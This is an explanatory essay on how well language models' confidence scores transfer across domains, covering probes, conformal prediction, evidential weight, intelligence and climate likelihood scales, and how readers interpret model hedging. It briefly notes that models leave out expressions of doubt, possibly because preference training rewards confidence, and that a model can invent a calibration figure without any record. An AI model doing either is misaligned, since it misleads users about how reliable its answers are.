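Training helped on SimpleQA, where the smaller model's ECE was 0.720 beforehand. Average overconfidence can't exceed ECE, so the model's average confidence after training was at most about 35%. It had become much less confident on these questions, but was still far too confident for an accuracy of 5%.

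TriviaQA and SimpleQA both ask for short facts, but the smaller model's error was more than three times as large on SimpleQA. A label such as "factual questions" is therefore too broad to establish domain validity.

Good calibration on the original questions can also be a poor guide to which method will transfer to other questions. Finlay and colleagues trained another version of each model with the two targets swapped. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated than the original on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024, but worse on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.529 compared with 0.296 for the original.

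An extreme case is a simplified version of an earlier method, which asks for confidence only before reasoning. With the larger model, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the best of any method, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely better than chance. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. A model that stated a confidence of about 0.80 on every question would have the same four ECEs. Accuracy on mathematics was 82.8%, so 0.80 looked well calibrated there. On SimpleQA, accuracy was 4.9%, so the same confidence was too high by about 0.76.

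### What probes carry over

Yang and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on others. These are some of the capability losses for gpt-oss-20b. The third set, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems.

| | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 65.1% | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| Loss, trained on TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 |
| Loss, trained on SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 |
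| Loss, trained on GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 |
| Loss, random scores | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.320 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a subject and inconsistently between subjects. These figures suggest that differences in success rates between the training sets may also explain the poor transfer. The SimpleQA probe was trained almost entirely on failures. A predictor that always gave 3.9%, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, would have had a loss of about 0.87 on GSM8K, and the probe did hardly better. The GSM8K probe was trained almost entirely on successes, and on SimpleQA it did slightly worse than a predictor that always gave 95.8%.

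The TriviaQA probe's training data included plenty of both, and the probe did well on the other two sets. On GSM8K it beat the probe trained on that set. It did less well with the other two models, with losses of 0.138 and 0.241 on GSM8K, but still beat random scores.

Mixed training data helped for the same reason. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a probe trained only on GSM8K had a loss of 0.604 on SimpleQA, while one trained on both GSM8K and TriviaQA had a loss of 0.040. The mixed probe did almost as well on GSM8K and TriviaQA as the probes trained on each set alone. On the MMLU exam questions, however, it did slightly worse than either single-set probe.

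Transfer can fail even when the share of successes is similar, so that share can't be the only factor. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. The study used five open models and nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Kale's method first trains a probe to score finished answers from the model's internal activity. It then trains a second predictor to reproduce those scores using only the activity before the model answers, so the second predictor can be used without generating an answer. With 500 training examples, the second predictor's average ECE was 0.19 on new questions from the same dataset, 0.27 on another dataset in the same subject and 0.56 in a different subject.

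An ECE of 0.56 is very bad for balanced data, since always stating 0.50 would have given at most 0.15. The 0.19 on familiar data is also worse than that, although the predictor could rank answers. Within a subject, the method beat an ordinary probe on the activity before answering. Between subjects, it did better at three of seven training sizes and worse at the other four, which Kale reports as a negative result.

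The most likely explanation is that a probe learns patterns of activity that accompany success on one kind of task, but those patterns mean something else, or nothing, on another. The experiment shows that the predictions fail but doesn't identify the cause.

### Corrections that partly transfer

Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence more accurately has worked better on new subjects. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that rate as its confidence. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini before and after training on the first three sets together.

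| Test set | In training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

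AUROC improved on all three new sets, but ECE improved on only two and got worse on TruthfulQA. The gains in ranking therefore transferred more reliably than the gains in the probabilities. This may be because the training procedure converts agreement into a probability using accuracy on the training questions, and the same level of agreement may not mean the same accuracy in law or medicine. The conversion has a large effect, since ECE on the training subjects was between 0.23 and 0.40 without it.

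Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions of the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. This did not improve its stated confidence in single answers, and training on single answers did not improve the comparisons. A calibration gain can therefore disappear when confidence is obtained in a different way, even on the same subject. Training on both tasks together lowered the ECE to 0.15 on MetaMedQA and LegalBench, and to 0.13 on TruthfulQA, which was still above the original 0.10.

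The most favorable transfer results come from Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They fitted Platt scaling on one dataset and used the corrected scores to choose hedging phrases, such as "probably", for answers to questions from another. The datasets were MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. Language models, used in place of readers, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Calibration error fell on average for every combination of datasets.

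A correction fitted on another dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the target dataset. For scores based on agreement among samples, the correction fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for the correction fitted on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with only a weak bias provides little signal for fitting a correction. A stronger correction from another dataset can then do better, provided both datasets are biased in the same direction.

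But lower error is a much weaker result than domain validity. The MMLU correction reduced the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 31%, leaving more than two-thirds of it. If a model is overconfident in nearly every domain, almost any correction that lowers its scores will reduce the error in nearly all of them, without ensuring that answers scored 0.80 are correct 80% of the time in any of them.

Comparisons between methods have a similar limitation. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a small separate network learned to predict correctness from a model's internal activity while the model was training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues report that the network's advantage over rival methods grew when they moved from mathematics to factual questions. This could happen even if every method got worse, as long as the rivals got worse faster. Still, the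 design fits the pattern in the probe results. The network learns from mistakes that the model makes early in training, and these become scarce once the model has improved.

### Could the link be roughly constant?

The opposite hypothesis is that the link between confidence and correctness hardly depends on the subject. The link would not depend on it at all if scores already reflected everything that affects accuracy. If a claim scored 0.80, for example, learning that it was about local history would not change the estimated chance that it was correct, because the model would already have lowered the score for any difficulty the subject caused.

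The best evidence for this is the 30-billion-parameter model's result on GPQA. Its accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than on mathematics, and the questions were multiple choice rather than numerical, but its ECE was only 0.025. Its average confidence must therefore have fallen by at least 19 points, without any training on such questions. The consistent gains in Yeh and colleagues' study also suggest that a model's errors in confidence are partly similar across subjects.

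The hypothesis doesn't hold as a general rule, though, because the same model had an ECE of 0.399 on SimpleQA. A more plausible claim is that the link may hold for some models and some scores, over a moderate range of subjects and difficulty.

Three conditions seem to separate the successes from the failures. The training questions included many the model got right and many it got wrong. The model's accuracy on the new questions was in or near the range seen in training. And the score, or the activity it came from, varied with difficulty in both the old and new subjects. Kale's results show that the first two aren't enough. All three are patterns noticed after the fact in a handful of experiments, mostly on small open models, so they are better for spotting likely failures than for predicting success.

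### Comparing a question with the calibration set

The easiest test is to go through the list of differences. A user can usually find out the model version, prompt, language, date range and whether web search was on. If any of these differs from the original check, the old result is for a different procedure. For the library question they might all match, leaving topic and difficulty as the open issues.

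Software can look for unfamiliar questions automatically. It represents each question as a list of numbers, usually from a model's internal activity, so that similar questions lie close together. One common measure of how far a new question x lies from the calibration set is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)],

where m is the average of the calibration questions and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. With a single number, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The software might flag any question farther out than 95% of a held-out batch of trivia questions. It would then flag about 5% of ordinary trivia questions too.

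The distance between questions is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. "When did the New York Public Library open?" and the same question about a small town's library may lie close together because their wording is almost identical, but a model is far more likely to know the answer to the first. A question about an unfamiliar branch of algebra might lie far from all the trivia questions but be easy for the model. Because the method uses only the questions, it also can't detect that a company has replaced the model behind the service, unless the list of numbers representing each question comes from that model.

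Another approach is to train a classifier to tell trivia questions from local-history ones. If it can't, the two sets are alike in every feature it can use. If it can, its output also supplies the weights for reweighting. When it gives a question probability p of being local history, the weight is

w = p/(1 − p) × n_A/n_B,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of trivia and local-history questions it trained on. With equal numbers, a trivia question that looks 90% like local history counts nine times. If hardly any trivia question looks like local history at all, the user has learned that reweighting won't work.

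### Fifty claims about local history

A small sample with known answers is better evidence than any of these comparisons. If the user randomly draws 50 local-history claims from those scored 0.80, checks them against town records, and finds that 27 are true, the observed accuracy is 54%. The 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 67% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

In a sample of 50 local-history claims scored 0.80, 27 were true. If 80% of such claims were true, a sample of that size would contain 27 or fewer true ones about three times in 100,000. The trivia result therefore doesn't apply to local history. A local-history score of 0.80 is better treated as a probability of roughly 0.54, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.40 to 0.67.

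Checking 50 claims can refute a calibration result much more easily than it can confirm one. If 40 of the 50 had been true, exactly 80%, the interval would have run from 0.67 to 0.89, which is compatible with the trivia result but also with a true rate of 0.70. To narrow the interval to about 0.05 on either side, the user would need to check roughly 250 claims if the rate is near 0.80, or nearly 400 if it is near 0.50.

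The sample also covers only one score. The user could assume that every local-history score is too high by the same amount in log-odds, which would lower 0.95 to about 0.85. But the user can't test that assumption with the 50 claims, because none of them scored 0.95.

How the user picks the claims matters as much as how many they check. The easiest opening dates to check are those on a library's own website, and a model is more likely to have learned them, so a sample of only those dates would overstate its accuracy on the rest. Fifty claims about a single town would also be a poor sample, because one bad source could make many of them wrong at once.

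### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated.

Suppose the user has 99 trivia questions with known answers. For each question, the user calculates a = 1 − score, using the model's score for the right answer, so a is large when the model gave that answer little support. The user then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values as a threshold. In general, with n questions and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value, where the brackets mean rounding up.

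If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer with a score of at least 0.15. If the scores are 0.80 for 1911, 0.15 for 1912 and 0.05 for 1913, the set is {1911, 1912}.

The proof starts with the new question's value of a, which the user can't see because the right answer is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all 100 values are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right answer is in the set.

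The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable. Questions drawn at random from one population are exchangeable. Ninety-nine trivia questions followed by one about local history are not, because the local-history question always comes last. If the right answer scores at least 0.15 for only 60% of local-history questions, the sets will contain the right answer for only 60% of them, regardless of how often they contain it for trivia questions.

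Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. Sets that contain the right answer for 99% of well-documented facts and 81% of obscure ones satisfy a 90% guarantee if the two kinds are equally common. A user who asks about an obscure fact then has an 81% chance of getting a set that contains the right answer, and the user cannot tell this from the method's output. Running the procedure separately for each kind of question fixes this, but only for the kinds that someone has named. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can extend such a guarantee to every individual question and still keep the sets usefully small.

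Reweighting can adapt conformal prediction to a new mix of questions, but it needs the same overlap as before. If the link has changed, the user needs new labelled questions. Suppose the user collects 99 about local history, and for at least ten of them the right year never appeared among the model's samples. Those right answers have a score of 0 and an a of 1, so the threshold is 1. The guarantee holds again, but only because the set now includes every possible year.

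### What follows without any labels

When no answers from the target population can be checked, the scores and questions alone can't establish calibration. They are logically compatible with every local-history claim scored 0.80 being true and with every one being false. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, such as that the link between scores and truth is unchanged or that false claims receive the same scores as before. The transfer experiments show that such assumptions can be off by several tenths.

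Unlabelled data can still refute a claim of good calibration, because contradictory answers can't both be true. Suppose two models answer the same 100 local-history questions, give every answer a score of 0.80, and name incompatible years for 60 of the questions. At least one answer to each of those 60 questions is false, so at least 60 of the 200 answers are false. The models' combined accuracy is therefore at most 70%, so at least one model is overconfident on these questions.

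The inference works in one direction only, because two models can also agree on wrong dates.

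## Reporting the four judgements to a reader

The library claim, with the date 1911, has a score of 0.80, but one of the five wordings gave 0.50. Among claims scored 0.80, 790 of 1,000 trivia claims were true, compared with only 27 of 50 local-history claims. The simplest report would give only the local-history rate, 0.54, as the probability that the library claim is true.

There is a serious argument for reporting only the final probability. A rational forecaster lowers a probability when the evidence is thin or past forecasts have been too high, so the final number already accounts for both. Reporting them separately could lead the reader to discount the claim twice.

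### Whether one probability is enough

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, supports reporting only the single number. It recommends the act with the best average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue for reporting more than a probability, but they accept that under this theory the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect a choice. Someone who has to bet on 1911 today should bet the same way whether the 0.54 comes from one web page or a month in the archives. Giving a range doesn't change this. If the right probability is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.68, the average is still 0.54.

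The economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds to the evidence behind it. He called the amount of relevant evidence the probability's weight, which the probability alone doesn't show. A rate of 54% has little weight if it comes from 27 true claims out of 50, and more if it comes from 270 out of 500. If the next ten claims all turn out false, the first rate drops to 45% and the second only to 53%.

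In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a related idea, resilience, which measures how far a probability would move if one learned other facts. For a list of possible findings e₁, e₂, …, a simple version is

resilience = 1 − max |P(y = 1 | eⱼ) − P(y = 1)|.

In the earlier calculation, the annual report would give the year as 1911 with probability 0.95 if that year is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Finding 1911 in the report would raise the probability that 1911 is right from 0.54 to 0.99, and finding another year would lower it to about 0.06. The largest change is 0.48, so the resilience is 0.52. If a fire had destroyed the records and the best remaining source could only move the probability to 0.50 or 0.58, the resilience would be 0.96, although the current probability would still be 0.54.

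This difference matters if the user can wait. The user then has good reason to look for the annual report, but little reason to look for a source that could hardly change the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria in 2012. Analysts could have put the odds at about even because they had plenty of good evidence on both sides, or because they had very little evidence. A policymaker who can wait for further intelligence has more reason to do so if the analysts have very little evidence.

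Expected utility theory can also compare acting now with acting after an inquiry, but the calculation requires the probabilities that each possible finding would produce, which 0.54 alone doesn't provide. So the objection is right that 0.54 is enough for a choice that has to be made now, but a reader deciding whether to inquire first also needs those other probabilities.

In 1982, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined a woman, Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better, but not which one. She gives each player a probability of 0.5 in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to prefer betting on the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed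 that she set aside the probabilities her evidence shows to be too unreliable, use the rest to find the worst expected result of each bet, and choose the bet whose worst expected result is best.

That rule makes weight matter even when no inquiry is possible, but it can reject bets that together guarantee a profit. Suppose Miss Julie can bet on either player in the lopsided match, winning $11 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. Each player might be almost certain to lose, so the rule rejects each bet when it is offered alone. Yet taking both would earn her $1 for certain. This is one reason many decision theorists regard such caution as a mistake. Whether or not they are right, the value of further inquiry is reason enough to tell a reader about the evidence.

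Another, more practical reply is that the objection assumes a rational forecaster produced the number, which isn't true of language models' scores. The score of 0.80 did not allow for the difference between trivia and local history, and someone had to check 50 claims to discover this. A reader who receives only a number can't tell whether anyone has made such an adjustment, or whether the number already reflects a newspaper article they have just found.

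### Weight of evidence and stability

Weight and stability are easy to confuse because both concern how much a probability moves. Stability concerns changes that carry no information, such as a new wording, while weight concerns new information, which should move a probability a lot if that probability was based on little information.

A model can give very stable scores on almost no evidence, as Xia and colleagues' results on PopQA suggest. Even if a model states 0.95 under every wording, a town record might still justify a very different probability. Conversely, a model with extensive evidence, such as a complete set of town records, might give different scores when someone changes the order of the pages.

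More samples don't add much weight either, since they mostly show how often the model answers 1911.

### Two scales in intelligence and climate reports

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have for years reported probability separately from the quality of their evidence. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets rules for the wording of analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and amended it in 2022. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, adopted its present guidance in 2010. Both documents give fixed meanings to words for likelihood.

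| US intelligence term | Range | Climate panel term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

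The two scales define words such as "likely" differently, so a probability of 60% is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The panel's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too. The library's 0.80 is on the boundary between two of the intelligence terms, which is a good reason to print the number next to the word.

Under the US directive, an analyst's confidence in a judgement may depend on the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it. They must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood term.

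The climate panel has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and the guidance warns readers not to interpret the result as a probability. Unlike US analysts, they can put both in one sentence. The panel's 2013 report on climate science described 1983 to 2012 as "likely" the warmest 30 years in 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". ("Agreement" there means agreement among studies and experts, not among samples from one model.)

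Even the people who write intelligence estimates mix up likelihood and confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2012 paper examines a 2007 US estimate about Iran's nuclear program. The estimate's introduction distinguished the two terms, but its main judgements used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both for the same prediction. A reader told with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons program couldn't tell what probability the analysts had in mind.

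Some people inside the agencies doubt that separate scales can work. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable", because the same factors affect both. It describes how years of revised guidance failed to end the confusion. Agencies disagreed about what should count towards confidence, and analysts seemed to use "moderate" in most reports. The paper considers better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement for confidence levels, and making no change.

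Its best example concerns two imaginary countries. It accepts a judgement, made with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but calls the combination of "almost certainly" and "low confidence" nonsensical.

This complaint has a mathematical basis. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities that new evidence might lead to. If the probability of an invasion is 0.97, the chance that new evidence will lower it to 0.50 or less is therefore at most 0.03/0.50, or 6%. In contrast, a probability of 0.50 could easily move to nearly 0 or nearly 1. So if "low confidence" means that the probability will probably change a lot, it does conflict with "almost certainly".

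The conflict disappears if low confidence means only that there is little evidence about the particular case. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a doctor who tells a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease, simply because hardly anyone has it. That estimate may be correct even though the doctor has run no tests. They also recount how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that it belonged to a weapons program, but could report this only with low confidence because analysts hadn't found the program's other parts. Bush decided not to attack it. Readers can't tell from the word "confidence" which of these meanings is intended, so it is clearer to report how much evidence there is and what could change the probability.

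### What officials did with the extra information

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people respond to such details when they receive them separately. They distinguish the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, a US school for mid-career military officers and officials.

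Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. In the rescue, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The descriptions also varied at random in whether the analysts had much or little reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated statements about whether to act, wait for more information, and worry about the ethics or politics of the decision.

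Each detail affected at least two of the four ratings. Support for acting depended on the probability, the amount of disagreement and the chance that more information would change the assessment. The effect of reliable evidence on support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Sensibly, participants were least willing to wait when the analysts mostly agreed and further investigation probably couldn't change the assessment. When it probably couldn't, average support for waiting was 4.31 out of 7 if the analysts mostly agreed and 5.01 if they disagreed. When it could, the averages were 5.19 and 5.32, a difference that could be chance.

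In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences varied systematically from question to question, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them.

These results are good evidence that readers can keep the concepts apart. They don't show that the extra information led to better decisions, because the scenarios were invented and had no right answer. Analysts who disagree about a probability can still average their views, so some of the reluctance to act may have been the same caution as Miss Julie's. The texts also described each kind of confidence in a plain sentence, and a single label such as "moderate confidence" might not have worked as well.

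### How readers interpret a model's confidence

Most people who use an AI system get no such sentences and instead infer how sure the model is from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works with 301 participants in the United States. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also took a confidence score from the model's token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

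| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The scores contained useful information about which answers were right, but readers received very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. All three models are old, but the experiment mainly tests how people respond to fluent explanations, and there is no obvious reason why more fluent explanations from newer models would mislead people less.

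In further experiments, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers responded strongly to these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the phrase to the model's score by keeping only the ratings in which a participant had happened to see the matching phrase. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, participants who also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves did not get more of them right. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one, and these readers usually couldn't.

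Models often leave out expressions of doubt. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that training may be responsible, because developers fine-tune models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer answers without such expressions. They add that an answer's confident wording and length may especially sway readers who know little about the subject.

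A more recent study gives less reason for optimism about matching words to confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps someone judge whether its answer is right. The measure averages the rater's accuracy over four kinds of case: right and wrong answers, each split into those that are easy and those that are hard to judge without an explanation. Random judgements would score 0.5.

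They ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, trying every proportion from none to all. If the confidence scores had been informative enough, rewriting only some of the responses should have worked best. The best results usually came from rewriting none or all of them, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

Two features of the experiment may explain much of the disagreement with Steyvers and colleagues. First, the raters in the hedging test were other language models. Zhu and colleagues had compared model raters with 19 students, but on mathematics answers without the added hedges. Second, raters had to call each answer right or wrong. Someone whose estimate falls from 95% to 60% because of a hedge will still call the answer right, but may now decide to look it up. The result suggests that hedging won't expose many errors when the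 model's confidence barely separates them from correct answers, but given these limits, it doesn't show that calibrated wording is useless to people.

New information worked better. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the response with other samples and point out where they disagreed, which raised the measure by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, where this did not work consistently, they had a stronger model check each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised it by 0.026 to 0.086. In the library example, telling the reader that the town's records give another year would help far more than adding "probably".

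Replacing words with graphics may not solve the problem of interpretation either. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) compared standard probability terms with graphics that showed probability by their darkness or thickness. Analysts distinguished probabilities better with words than with thickness, and about as well with words as with darkness. They differed considerably from one another in all three formats.

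### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published during 2025, sets norms for how the company's models should express doubt. They should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and take particular care when the stakes are high. They should normally use conversational language, but can give percentages when the user asks for them or the context calls for them. The document ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

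The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution treats it as part of honesty that Claude should be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning. On this view, a model that sounds more certain than it is has done something wrong even if this doesn't change what the user does.

The two approaches would lead to similar replies about the library, but neither specifies how sure a model must be before it answers. OpenAI's ranking gives only an order, but whether to answer at 0.54 depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on the user.

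A norm also can't provide the facts a model needs to follow it. When a model answers a question in a conversation, it normally has no record of its past claims or which of them were true, and no access to the other 99 samples it might have produced. It may have read about the calibration of earlier models during training, but those figures describe other systems. If someone asks how often it is right when it says 80%, it can produce a plausible percentage without any record to base it on.

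The company or person running the model can supply the record in the prompt. The record should give the model version, the scoring method, the kind of question, the number of claims checked and the share that were true. Without a record, the model should report that nobody has measured the calibration of such claims, and should not give a number instead.

### A report on the library

With the results from the example, a full report could read as follows.

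> There is a roughly even chance, about 54%, that the library opened in 1911. Of 50 other local-history claims with the same score, 27 were true, but with so few claims the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. The model gave 1911 in 80 of 100 answers, though the result depended on the wording. One version of the question produced 1911 in only 10 of 20 answers and should be checked for a change of meaning. On general trivia, 79% of claims with this score were true, but that figure should not be used here because the local-history claims were true much less often. Nobody has yet consulted the town's records, and an annual report from the time could settle the question.

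The probability comes first because it is the figure the reader can act on. The report states it for local-history claims with this score, since a probability without a stated group would raise the reference class problem again. The report includes the trivia result only because a reader who has seen the score of 0.80 may otherwise trust that score. It describes the evidence instead of giving it a confidence level, so readers don't have to guess what "moderate" means.

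In ordinary conversation, one sentence is enough: "It may have been 1911, but that's close to a coin toss, so check the town's records if the date matters." A short version may also be safer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, so readers could take four paragraphs of detail as a sign that the answer is good.

A model without any of these results can't honestly call it a coin toss. It could say, "I think it was 1911, but I haven't checked a source, and I could easily be wrong about the date of a small library."

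### Cheap and costly errors

The best advice depends on what the user will do with the date. Let G be the benefit of using a right date and L the cost of using a wrong one, with leaving the date out counting as zero. If the user has to decide without checking, using the date is worthwhile when

p > L/(G + L).

The table compares the advice at the original score of 0.80 with the advice at 0.54.

| Cost of a wrong date, relative to the benefit of a right one | Probability needed | Advice at 0.80 | Advice at 0.54 |
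|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.09 | Use it | Use it |
| Equal | 0.50 | Use it | Use it, just |
| Three times | 0.75 | Use it | Leave it out |
| Twenty times | 0.95 | Leave it out | Leave it out |

The poor transfer from trivia to local history changes the advice only when a wrong date does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The advice stays the same for a casual remark, where 0.54 is enough certainty, and for an engraved plaque, where even 0.80 is too little.

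The range from 40% to 67% also matters in only one row. When the loss and benefit are equal, the true rate could be on either side of the 0.50 threshold, so checking more local-history claims might change the decision. In the other rows, the whole range is on one side of the threshold, so narrowing it wouldn't change the decision.

Looking up the date itself can help in every row, but it isn't always worth the trouble. Suppose a right date is worth $1 in a photo caption, where a mistake costs ten cents, and $500 on a plaque, where a mistake costs $10,000. Using 1911 in the caption without checking is worth about 49 cents on average, so a search certain to find the right year is worth at most 51 cents. Without a search, it's better to leave the date off the plaque, so the same search is worth up to $500 there.

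A model that refuses to answer unless it is nearly certain holds every answer to the standard a plaque needs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model with a well-calibrated score that has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. That may be a good trade for dates on plaques, but in a photo caption it would be better to give the doubtful date and say that nobody has checked it.
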